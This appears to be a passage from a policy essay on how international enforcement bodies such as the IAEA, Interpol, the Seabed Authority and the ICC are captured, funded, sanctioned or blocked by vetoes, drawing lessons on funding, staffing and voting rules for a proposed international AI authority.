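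His successor, the Japanese diplomat Yukiya Amano, faced the opposite accusation. Leaked American cables from 2009 described him as "solidly in the US court on every key strategic decision", including senior appointments and Iran (Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court'*). Another cable called him a director "of all states, but in agreement with us" (Gulf News' *Disclosure puts IAEA head and Iran on collision path*). The embassy wrote this after Amano had narrowly won election but before he took office. He refused to discuss the cable but said his investigation of Iran was factual and objective (Fox News' *UN nuke chief attacks Iran's lack of cooperation*).

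The cables record what American diplomats thought Amano had promised, and a candidate who needs votes may tell several embassies what they want to hear. John Large, a British nuclear consultant, told the Monitor that bias could hardly affect the inspections themselves because so many people scrutinise them. Amano's later record partly supports that view, because his agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal, including after President Trump abandoned it in 2018. A director could still affect which questions inspectors pursue and how sharply a report describes the answers, and outsiders would find that hard to detect.

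### Single terms and the next job

An official who wants a second term has to please the governments that grant it. The European Court of Human Rights removed this incentive in 2010, when it replaced its judges' renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. Its judges sit on cases against their own countries, so favouritism is unusually easy to measure. *Judicial independence and impartiality*, by Molbæk-Steensig and Alexandre Quemy, found that judges on single terms wrote more opinions criticising the states that had appointed them and fewer defending those states. The new rule also applied to judges already on the court, so researchers could compare the same people before and after. Those who lost the chance of reappointment became less likely to favour their own country.

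*Shaping the Bench*, a study of the EU's Court of Justice, finds less reason to worry about renewable terms. Governments do drop judges for ideological reasons, even though the judges vote in secret. But they reappoint most of them, partly because they value judges whose colleagues trust them with important cases. Unlike the human rights court, the EU court does not publish individual votes, so governments have less to punish its judges for. The head of an inspectorate signs every report, which makes the human rights court the closer comparison.

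Limiting the head of an inspectorate to a single term removes the incentive to seek reappointment, but they may still hope for a better job elsewhere. Rafael Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General is an example. Geo News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026) described him as the frontrunner in July. By November he was second in the Security Council's eighth informal ballot, with nine members in favour and four against, according to unnamed sources cited by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *格罗西：对自己的联合国秘书长候选人资格审议持乐观态度* (2026). There is no evidence that he has softened a report to win votes. But throughout the campaign he has been reporting on Iran to several governments that can end his candidacy, and Iran's supporters can use this to discredit accurate findings. A rule could bar the head of an inspectorate from seeking another international post until,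 say, two years after leaving.

### Interpol's president and the Emirati donation

Interpol's president serves a single four-year term, but the post is part-time and unpaid, and its holder keeps a full-time job at home, according to INTERPOL's *Role of the President*. The president therefore still answers to one government. Meng Hongwei, a Chinese vice-minister who became president in 2016, disappeared on a visit to China in 2018. The authorities had arrested him, and Interpol learned of his resignation while he was in custody. A court later sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for bribery.

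In November 2021 Interpol's members elected Major General Ahmed Naser al-Raisi, inspector general of the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), as president. Two British men had accused him of being responsible for their torture in Emirati detention. The UAE says the allegations are baseless. A French judge opened an inquiry, and al-Raisi reportedly did not answer a summons, according to ICIJ's *Scottish authorities will not investigate Emirati Interpol president, police say* (2024). Human Rights Watch's *Interpol* (2021) pointed out that his own office was responsible for investigating complaints against the Emirati police.

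The UAE had also become one of Interpol's larger donors. In March 2017 it pledged 50 million euros to the Interpol Foundation for a Safer World, a charity in Geneva, to pay for seven Interpol projects. Its compulsory dues that year were 231,064 euros. Calvert-Smith, a former head of public prosecutions in England, wrote *Undue Influence* at the request of victims of Emirati abuses. He equates the pledge to more than 40% of Interpol's 2017 income, but this is an exaggeration, as he partly concedes, because the money was spread over several years. Interpol spent 6.88 million euros of it in 2018, which was about 17% of all additional contributions that year and roughly thirty times the UAE's 2017 dues.

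Interpol's published accounts named the foundation as the donor. An Interpol spokesperson confirmed in 2021 that all the money the foundation passed on came from the UAE (Red Notice Law Journal's *The United Arab Emirates, INTERPOL's Funding* (2021)). The foundation closed in November 2023. Interpol says it had completed its projects.

Calvert-Smith concludes that the UAE was seeking improper influence, but in his chapter on funding he calls the question of whether it was buying influence "perhaps a different issue". Nobody has shown publicly that Interpol approved an Emirati notice because of the donation, or that al-Raisi intervened in one. The president sets the Executive Committee's agenda and decides who may speak, while staff in Lyon screen the notices. The evidence better supports the claim that the UAE gained standing and access than the claim that it captured Interpol. That access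 still matters because the Executive Committee must approve any long suspension of an abusive country.

Calvert-Smith also criticised the election itself, because Interpol published no list of candidates in advance and let them enter after the General Assembly had opened, which left outsiders no time to examine them. In 2025, by contrast, INTERPOL (2025) named four candidates for president a month before the vote in Marrakech. Lucas Philippe of France won 84 of the 164 votes and Turkey's candidate 60 (Le7tv's *France’s Lucas Philippe Elected in Marrakech New Interpol President* (2025)). One election is not enough to tell whether publicity affected the result, but journalists and campaigners at least knew whom to investigate.

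### Earmarked donations and compulsory dues

Members pay compulsory dues (assessed contributions) set by a formula. Each country's dues to Interpol for 2025 consisted of a fixed 32,988 euros and a share based mainly on the size of its economy. The General Assembly decides how Interpol spends this money. Earmarked donations, by contrast, pay for a project that the donor has agreed to in advance. If the donor loses interest, the project's staff may lose their jobs, so managers have a reason to please the donor even if it never asks for anything. Earmarks also change what an organisation is good at. For example, a donor may pay for a new police database and leave dues to cover the reviewers who must check its entries.

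The Heritage Foundation's *Interpol Needs Improved Financial Transparency to Restore Its Integrity*, from a conservative American think tank, argues that the less Interpol relies on dues, the more it will depend on autocracies. It recommends larger dues and fewer donations. In 2021, at the same assembly that elected al-Raisi, members agreed to raise dues by 22 million euros above inflation over three years. INTERPOL's *Financial Statements 2024* record that the increase was complete. Dues rose from about 59 million euros in 2019 to 94 million in 2024, but donations grew almost as fast, so the share of Interpol's income that came from dues rose only from about 41% to 44%.

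Larger dues would not have helped Bustani, because the threat against him was about dues. Under any formula based on wealth, the biggest economies owe the largest shares, and they gain most of the leverage because they can threaten to stop paying. Donations also let a small, rich country buy attention. An organisation can limit both kinds of influence by capping each member's contributions and keeping a reserve that would cover a year without its largest payer.

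### Aid to Security Council members

A government can also spend money on the members who vote. Five of the ten temporary seats on the UN Security Council change hands every year, which gives economists a way to test this. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received while it held a seat with the aid it received at other times between 1946 and 2001. American aid rose by 59% during a country's term, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8%. A typical country received about $16 million more a year from the United States, and about $45 million more in years when the Council was in the news for a major crisis. The aid fell back almost as soon as the country left the Council.

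Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland found a similar pattern at the International Monetary Fund, where the United States has the largest vote. *Global Horse Trading* (2009) used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and showed that temporary Council members were more likely to receive IMF loan programmes. *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015) examined 314 loans to 101 countries and found that Council members' loans carried about 30% fewer policy conditions.

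The main difficulty with these studies is that Council membership is not random. Governments campaign for seats, and a country that is already becoming more important may win both a seat and more aid. In 2013, Omar Bashir and Darren Lim raised this problem against a related claim, that Council service damages a country's economy and democracy, and argued that fairer comparisons did not support it. Kuziemko and Werker's result is less vulnerable to the problem, because a country's general importance is unlikely to rise when it is elected and fall back two years later.

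The studies also do not show that the money changed any votes. A government might pay members who already agree with it, or a new member might get more money because it has more meetings with American officials. The evidence of punishment is better. In November 1990 Yemen voted against authorising force against Iraq. An American diplomat told its ambassador that this would be the most expensive vote he ever cast, and the United States stopped aid worth about 70 million dollars.

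Short terms limit how long a payment buys influence, but they also make every new member worth approaching. A secret ballot stops the buyer from checking how a member voted, but it also hides the vote from the member's own citizens. Publishing all aid and loans to council members would cost little, though many of these payments were already public and economists still took decades to notice the pattern. The number of votes a buyer needs depends on the voting rule.

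### Mining companies and the International Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority, in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters and must protect the environment there. It must do both for the benefit of all humanity. Companies apply through a government that sponsors them, and they pay fees to the authority. A company from a rich country that wants to explore must survey two areas of similar value and give one up, with its data, for developing countries to use.

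In August 2022 Eric Lipton reported in *The New York Times* that, from 2007, the authority's staff had given executives of a Canadian mining company data showing which of these reserved areas were most valuable. The authority denied sharing data improperly. The venture that became The Metals Company later obtained rights in reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by small Pacific states, including Nauru and Tonga. The sponsorship itself was lawful, since a poor country with no ships or engineers needs a company as a partner. But the data had been set aside to help poor countries bargain, and a company that already knew the best sites could choose the country that would ask for the least.

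In February 2019 the company's chief executive, Gerard Barron, addressed the authority's Council from Nauru's seat. In 2021 Nauru used a treaty clause that gave the Council two years to finish its mining rules, which suited the company's timetable. The Council missed the deadline. The commission that examines applications meets mostly in private, and its members have included employees of state agencies that hold exploration contracts.

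Michael Lodge, secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, appeared in a promotional video for The Metals Company. He sought a third term in 2024 with the sponsorship of Kiribati, one of the company's partners. Lipton reported that Kiribati's ambassador had suggested that his opponent, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, withdraw in exchange for a senior post. Lodge said he had no part in it. Carvalho won by 79 votes to 34 after promising more openness. Publicity and the election had reduced the company's access to the authority, and in April 2025 it applied for permission to mine from the United States, which has never joined the authority.

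### Shipping companies and the International Maritime Organization

Governments at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, may appoint anyone to their delegations. InfluenceMap, a British research group, found in *Corporate Capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that company or trade-association employees helped represent 31% of the countries at a recent meeting of the IMO's environment committee. A shipowner's engineer may be the only person in a small country's delegation who understands ship engines, but other delegates could easily mistake the engineer's views for the government's.

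The Marshall Islands, a low-lying Pacific state, has one of the world's largest ship registers. A private company in Virginia runs the register and for years also largely ran the country's representation at the IMO. When the foreign minister, Tony deBrum, came to London in 2015 to ask for limits on shipping's greenhouse gas emissions, he had to insist on taking his own country's seat, as Matt Apuzzo and Sarah Hurtes reported in *The New York Times* in 2021. The country's position later changed, and in 2021 it and Solomon Islands proposed a levy of $100 per tonne of emissions.

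The IMO agreed in 2018 to halve shipping's emissions by 2050, and in 2023 to aim for net zero around then. Industry delegates could not prevent either decision, and by 2023 some large shipping companies wanted common rules. In October 2025 governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone adopting the measures that would enforce the 2023 goal, after the United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions. Removing company employees from national delegations would have made it clearer whom delegates represented, but it would not have prevented that vote.

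### AI companies and an AI authority

An AI authority would depend on the companies it regulates more than either of these bodies does. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman (2021) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA, but would leave most technical standards to industry because laws change too slowly. He also describes the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on limits to gene-splicing. Almost all of them worked at public institutions, and the field was small enough for most of the world's leading researchers to attend. By contrast, many of the people who best understand how to train advanced AI models now work for a few companies, which can pay far more than an international civil service.

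The authority would also need a lot of computing power to test large models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%. An authority that rented chips would probably be a customer of the companies it inspected. The authority would also rely on those companies for information. If a new method made training ten times cheaper, the authority would have to lower its limits, but the company that invented it would know first. That company could keep quiet or recommend a limit that its own next model would meet and a smaller rival's would not.

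Inspectors who expect to work for a company later may go easy on it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission who later joined private law firms had generally pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show future employers their skill. An AI inspector is more like the patent examiner, because the likely future employer is the company being inspected.

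Long bans on changing jobs would deter the people the authority most needs. The OPCW limits most of its staff to seven years, partly to stop them from becoming entrenched, and has had to make exceptions to bring back experienced inspectors. The AI authority could instead offer long contracts, make recruits sell their shares in AI companies, and keep them away from their former employers' files. It could bar departing inspectors for one year from joining any company they have inspected, and pay their salary during that year.

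The authority should be funded by members' dues, with a cap on each member's share. If companies must pay, they should pay a flat levy in advance, because an authority that depended on licence fees would lose income whenever it refused to license a training run. The global AI authority should own enough chips to check companies' results itself. Company engineers could give evidence under their employers' names, but should not sit in national delegations.

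The director would face the strongest pressure. Both draft treaties against superintelligence let a small council dismiss the director, so governments could lawfully carry out the kind of dismissal that the tribunal condemned in Bustani's case.

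## Powerful states that escape the rules

A government that cannot dismiss the head of an enforcement body may still escape the body's rules. Some strong states have won exemptions in founding treaties, ended monitoring with a veto, or punished the officials who investigated them. Weaker states rarely have these options. An enforcement body can therefore serve strong states even if no one has captured it. Its staff may apply the rules honestly wherever they can, while the strongest countries remain beyond their reach and help choose the targets.

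### Two classes of nuclear state

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the only nuclear-weapon states are the five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, the five promise to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. Each of the five can also veto amendments to the treaty.

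The five recognized nuclear-weapon states accept some inspections, but only voluntarily. The United States offered to accept them in 1967, partly because West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries but not their American competitors. The IAEA chooses from a list of civilian plants and visits few of them, since it learns little by checking for secret bombs in a country that is allowed to have them openly.

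India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons. In the first three, the IAEA inspects only particular plants, often because a foreign supplier required the inspections. It has never inspected Israel's reactor at Dimona, which outside experts regard as the source of the plutonium for Israel's weapons.

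India gained some of the benefits of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without joining it. In 1974 it tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused to supply countries without full inspections. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which then opened 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors. Supporters of the exemption argued, correctly for India, that some inspections were better than none, but Brazil and South Africa had given up their weapons programmes and accepted full inspections to get the same trade.

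### The end of the North Korea panel

The Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to track how governments enforced its sanctions on North Korea. The eight experts included a Russian and a Chinese citizen, and the Council renewed their mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April.

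Russia had voted for the sanctions, which ban North Korea from selling weapons. By 2024 it was firing North Korean missiles at Ukraine, and the panel was investigating. In the panel's last days, experts who had examined debris in Kharkiv told the sanctions committee that it came from a North Korean ballistic missile. Russia's ambassador said that the panel had begun repeating biased Western material and that the Council should set an end date for the sanctions. This does not explain why Russia wanted to stop anyone from recording breaches while the sanctions remained in force, though the complaint about sanctions without an end date is reasonable, since any permanent member can veto their removal.

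Russia could end the panel with its veto because the panel's mandate expired each year, whereas the sanctions have no end date. If the panel had been permanent, Russia would have needed nine votes and no veto from another permanent member to abolish it.

In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other allies created the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to replace the panel. Its first report, in May 2025, found that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024. Its second estimated that North Korean hackers had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency in under two years. The new team can criticise Russia freely, which the panel could not always do. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of pressing the panel's experts to soften a report on Russian breaches.

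The replacement team lacks the panel's standing. The Council had urged every government to answer the panel's questions, and the panel included experts from Russia and China. A shipping company in Singapore that ignores the new team is turning down a request from the United States and ten of its allies rather than from the UN. The team's evidence may be just as good, but a government can now more easily dismiss it as the work of one group of countries.

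### The disputed return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an unusual procedure, called snapback, to stop a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted the Council's sanctions on Iran but let any country in the deal report "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not protect Iran by themselves.

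The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later. In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer part of the deal.

Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay snapback by six months also won four votes. On 28 September the UN restored the old sanctions list.

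Iran, Russia and China say that none of this was lawful. They argue that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves, by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023, and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They therefore hold that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the old sanctions ended permanently. The Europeans reply that they had begun the dispute procedure in 2020 and that the resolution requires only that a participant believe Iran is in serious breach.

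The European reading fits the text better, because the resolution does not make a country's right to complain depend on its own conduct. Iran's objection to the deal's design is stronger. Snapback could punish Iran for breaking the deal, but the deal had no penalty for the United States leaving it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, concludes more generally that a major power can withdraw from an agreement when its leaders change their minds.

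The dispute carried over into 2026 without a ruling, since no court has automatic power to decide it. Western governments treat the sanctions as binding, while Russia and China treat them as void and can each block the sanctions committee from acting. The restored resolutions ban sales of tanks, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons to Iran, and Russia and China are the most likely sellers. Snapback allowed the sanctions to be restored without the risk of a veto, but it could not make a permanent member comply with them.

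### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression when national courts will not. It has 125 member states, which, as DW notes, do not include the United States, Russia or China. In 2020 the court authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel as well as the Taliban. In November 2024 it issued an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister of Israel, which is also not a member.

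In February 2025 President Trump signed an executive order allowing sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court. The US Treasury office that runs sanctions bases the measures on a law that gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency (OFAC, 2025).

| Date | Targets of US sanctions |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, then chief prosecutor |
| June 2025 | Four judges |
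| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors |
| December 2025 | Two judges |
| August 2026 | The court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer |
| 9 October 2026 | The court itself |

After the August 2026 round, nine of the ICC's 18 judges were under US sanctions, according to Bernama's *ICC Rejects New US Sanctions, Calls Them ‘Flagrant Attack’ On Judicial Independence* (2026). When the United States sanctioned two judges in December 2025, Rubio (2025), in *Sanctioning ICC Judges Directly Engaged in the Illegitimate Targeting of Israel*, gave as one reason that they had voted against Israel's appeal three days earlier.

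One of the judges, Kimberly Prost, had been the first UN Ombudsperson. In Judicature International's *Sanctioned Judge Speaks* (2026), she says her only connection to any American case was a temporary seat on the appeals panel that approved the Afghanistan investigation. The prosecutor set aside the American part a year later. After she was sanctioned, she immediately lost her credit cards, wherever the issuing bank was based, because the card networks are American. Some European banks returned transfers to her and others blocked the money, although American sanctions do not bind them. Colleagues lost the visas they needed to see their children in the United States.

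People on the UN's Al-Qaida list can petition the Ombudsperson, but Prost can only go to American courts. Three of the judges are suing there, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. Associated Press' *Cut off by their banks and even iced out by Alexa* (2025) reports that sanctions on an earlier prosecutor ended only when Joe Biden became president.

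The court itself also depended on American companies. Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026) describes an evidence system run by a Chicago firm, another run by a Boston firm, and heavy use of Microsoft software. Breaking the sanctions can bring twenty years in prison or a fine of a million dollars, so suppliers have reason to restrict their services more than the law requires. The Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account, but Microsoft denies having stopped its services to the court.

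Until October 2026 the damage was limited. Staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft withdrew, and the prosecutor's office slowed down for some months, but Benjamin Thorne, a British legal scholar, told Justice Info that investigations had continued. Prost says the sanctions have not affected any judgment. She would have to say this even if it were false, and outsiders cannot see which cases a prosecutor quietly decides not to bring. Prost worries more about future judges, because lawyers with children or careers in the United States may choose not to stand for election.

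Sanctions on the whole court threaten much more. The Associated Press had reported fears that the court would be unable to pay its staff or support protected witnesses. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’: Trump administration vows to dismantle International Criminal Court* that the October measures cut the court off from American technology, financial services and dollars, and gave American businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Eight allies of the United States, including Britain, Japan and Germany, objected in a joint statement.

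The court had begun to reduce its dependence a year earlier, when it announced a move from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, free software developed by a German public company. Osvaldo Zavala Giler, who runs the court's administration, said the change was necessary "even if this is expensive, inefficient and inconvenient in the short term", according to Brussels Signal (2025). Nobody was asking which country the court's suppliers came from when Herman von Hebel held the same post, from 2013. Member states share the blame for the late start. Von Hebel told Justice Info that they had insisted on zero growth in the budget, which hurt the court's computer security.

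The European Union could also use its blocking statute, a 1996 law that forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the European Commission to apply it before a temporary American licence expires on 7 April 2027. On 4 December the EU's justice commissioner would still not say whether the Commission would do so (Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*). The statute may do little by itself. When the EU extended it in 2018 to protect trade with Iran, the oil company Total and other large firms left Iran anyway rather than lose the American market. The International Criminal Court could more easily keep a small Dutch bank that has no American business.

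### The American objection to the court

The U.S. State Department, in *Advancing the United States’ Campaign to Address the Threat* (2026), accuses the court of claiming authority over nationals of countries that never consented to it. The accusation rests on a sound principle, that a treaty cannot impose duties on a state that has not joined. DW reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also sees a danger to Americans who enforce Trump's immigration policies or strike suspected drug boats.

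The court answers that it claims authority over people, and only for crimes in certain places. It can try a non-member's citizen if the alleged crime took place on a member's territory. An American who commits murder in Paris already faces a French court, and the United States has never signed an agreement removing that risk. On this reasoning, Afghanistan could pass its power over crimes on its soil to the ICC. American lawyers reply that Afghanistan had no such power to pass on, because it had agreed to leave crimes by American troops to American courts. That is a serious legal argument about Afghanistan, but it does not apply to countries without such an agreement.

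Washington's own record weakens its general objection to the International Criminal Court trying nationals of non-member countries. Zoryan Institute's *Rubio’s Threat to Dismantle the International Criminal Court Is Doomed to Fail* points out that the US Senate passed a resolution in March 2022 supporting the court's involvement over Ukraine. Russia, like the United States, is not a member. The UN Security Council can also refer cases from non-member countries to the court, as it did for Sudan in 2005, when the United States abstained, and for Libya in 2011, when it voted in favour. American lawyers can argue that these referrals are different, because Sudan and Libya accepted the Council's authority when they joined the UN. But Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014, and any permanent member could veto a referral of itself or a friendly country. If the court could reach non-members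 only through the Council, it could try nationals of weak countries but never those of the United States, Russia or China.

A government can reject the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction without punishing its judges. It could argue the point before the court, as Israel has, or investigate the alleged crimes itself, which would normally require the court to leave the case to that government. The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026) reports that the EU welcomed Washington's readiness to discuss its concerns with the court's members. JURIST's *US to seek dismantling of International Criminal Court, Rubio announces* (2026) notes that only the court's members can dissolve it. The United States therefore cannot abolish the court, but it can make the court very expensive to run.

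### The argument for unequal privileges

In San Francisco in 1945, smaller countries objected to the veto that the UN Charter would give the five permanent members of the Security Council. Tom Connally, an American senator, told their delegates that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but that they would also have torn up the Charter. He tore up a copy of the draft as he spoke. Most governments judged that having the great powers in the UN was worth accepting the veto.

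The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers the best evidence that letting powerful states escape some rules can be worthwhile. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Countries that never wanted the bomb were the most willing to sign, so the small number does not by itself show that the treaty worked. In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how favourable each government already was to nuclear restraint. They still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. American promises to defend allies probably also helped limit the spread.

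The ICC offers no exemption to great powers, and the three strongest, the United States, Russia and China, stayed out. But equal rules do not always keep them away. All three joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons for every member and gives no state a veto on its Executive Council. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Enforcement is also unequal. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but Russia could block stronger action in the Security Council.

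Strong states may have accepted the chemical weapons ban because they no longer valued the weapons much. They are more likely to demand privileges over a technology they consider decisive. The case for granting those privileges depends on whether the privileged states are the main source of the danger. A treaty that keeps twenty more countries from getting nuclear weapons does a great deal of good even if five countries keep theirs.

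Privileges also tend to last. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members could have made renewal depend on disarmament. They instead extended it indefinitely in exchange for promises, and the members without nuclear weapons thereby gave up their best means of pressure. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

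### Two countries with most of the compute

According to estimates that Gomes cites, the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI supercomputing performance. An AI treaty that copied the two nuclear classes would therefore regulate only about a tenth of it. That might be acceptable if the main fear were a terrorist group or a small dictatorship with a dangerous model. It would not address the fear behind the strictest proposals, which is that superintelligence built anywhere, including in California or Beijing, could kill everyone. To address that fear, both countries would have to accept inspections at least as strict as anyone else's, and any veto they obtained should not let them keep inspectors out of their own data centres.

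They might accept this because each fears the other's AI, but neither had much reason to care whether the ICC could prosecute the other's soldiers. Other countries also have more leverage over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan produces most of those chips. The Netherlands and Taiwan could make supplies conditional on equal inspections. The pressure would work slowly because existing chips would keep running. Taiwan may also be reluctant to apply it because it depends on American protection.

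Privileges in the treaty should lapse unless members renew them, while inspections should continue unless members vote to end them. The North Korea panel lacked this protection because its mandate expired unless it was renewed. Members should also agree in advance on what happens if a great power withdraws, because the Iran deal provided an automatic penalty only for Iran.

Pearce, in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, suggests studying the ICC because an AI treaty would have to reach private companies, which could otherwise move banned work to a lenient country. The court's jurisdiction would be too narrow, because it covers crimes on members' soil, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow attacks on projects in countries that never signed. The United States could hardly defend that power while maintaining that the ICC may not try Americans without American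 consent.

An authority that offended Washington could lose its bank accounts, email and rented computing power within weeks, and it would need far more computing power than a court. It should keep its own chips in several countries, hold its reserves in several currencies and run software it can maintain without the supplier. Before the authority opens, its members should pass laws requiring their banks to keep serving its staff. The court's European members are still debating such protection almost two years after the first sanctions.

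## Voting rules and shared control

A government that wants to misuse an international authority from the inside usually needs other members' votes, or at least their silence. Requiring more members to agree prevents more abuse, but it also protects more violators from enforcement. How bad this trade-off is depends heavily on whether members decide independently.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

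Suppose a council has n members, an action needs k votes, and each member supports it with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it passes is

P = Σ C(n, j) × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Each term is the chance that exactly j members vote yes.

This example uses a council of 15 members, the size of the UN Security Council, voting on two proposals. Each member has a 30% chance of supporting an abusive proposal, such as closing a rival's data centre on invented evidence, and an 80% chance of supporting a justified one. These figures are illustrative, so the results can help compare voting rules but do not predict how often a real council would make the wrong decision.

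| Rule | Abusive action passes | Justified action passes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 15 | 1.5% | 98% |
| 12 of 15 | 0.01% | 65% |
| All 15 | 1 in 70 million | 3.5% |
| 9 of 15, with five vetoes | 0.09% | 33% |
| Both members of a council of two | 9% | 64% |

Requiring nine votes out of 15 works well because individual misjudgments tend to cancel out. Under unanimity, a single doubter can block action against a violator. The five vetoes cause nearly all the loss in the fourth row, since the chance that all five veto holders vote in favor is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The real Security Council does somewhat better because, by long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not block a decision.

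A council of two makes both kinds of mistake more often than a council of 15 that needs nine votes to act. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty run by a council of two, with the United States and China deciding by consensus. Adding members without vetoes would make both kinds of mistake rarer, if the United States and China would accept it.

A high voting threshold gives little protection unless members must actively vote in favor, so unanimity is less safe than its row in the table suggests. In 2001, a UN sanctions committee that decided by consensus listed three Swedes on weak evidence. Its members only had to refrain from objecting, which is much easier than voting yes. If each of 15 members independently lets a bad proposal through 95% of the time, it passes 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

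Governments can also reintroduce a proposal that fails. If an abusive proposal has a 1.5% chance of passing each time and members judge it afresh, it has about a 14% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

### Bloc voting

Now suppose a patron controls five of the 15 votes. Countries receive extra aid while they sit on the Security Council, which suggests that large powers think such votes are worth courting. An abusive action the patron favours needs only four of the other ten votes, and its chance of passing rises from 1.5% to 35%. The patron can also protect a violator, because a justified action it opposes needs nine of the other ten votes and passes 38% of the time instead of 98%.

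Voting blocs make abuse more likely even without a corrupt patron. Suppose five of the 15 members are allies who all vote with whichever of them has studied the case, and that member is as likely as any other to support the abusive action. The action then passes about 10.5% of the time, seven times as often as when all 15 members decide separately.

With a higher threshold of 12 of 15, the patron's abusive action passes only about 1% of the time, but the patron can block everything because only ten other votes remain. An authority could instead require agreement across groups. The Council of the International Seabed Authority is divided into chambers of states with different interests in mining, and a majority in any chamber can block a decision of substance. If an AI authority had three groups of five and needed three votes in each, a patron who controlled all of one group would get the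 abusive action through only 2.7% of the time. Without a patron, the justified action would pass 84% of the time, but a captured group could always stop it. The rule therefore suits punishments better than inspections, which a violator's allies should not be able to prevent.

### What happens when members disagree

A voting rule also determines what happens when no proposal gets enough votes. Suppose a sanction needs nine of 15 votes to pass. If it has no end date and lifting it also takes nine votes, any seven members can keep it in force. If it expires every year unless nine members renew it, any seven can end it.

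A single state with a veto can keep sanctions in place if they have no end date, or end them if they need renewal. The UN's 1990 embargo on Iraq had no end date, so the United States or Britain could keep it in place alone. In 1993 the American legal scholar David Caron called this power the "reverse veto". The Security Council's sanctions on people accused of obstructing peace in Mali needed renewal, and they ended after Russia vetoed it in August 2023, although 13 members voted in favour. Mali's military government, which relied on Russian mercenaries, had asked for the sanctions to end.

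An expiry date protects innocent people on a list, but if members can veto renewal, one government can also end penalties on its friends. The authority could avoid this by letting nine of 15 members renew a penalty without a veto. On the assumptions above, a justified penalty would then have an 83% chance of surviving ten yearly renewals. Renewal is a weak check if members just repeat their last vote, so the authority should require a new report on the evidence each time. For removals, the Security Council went further by using reverse consensus, under which sanctions end unless every member wants to keep them.

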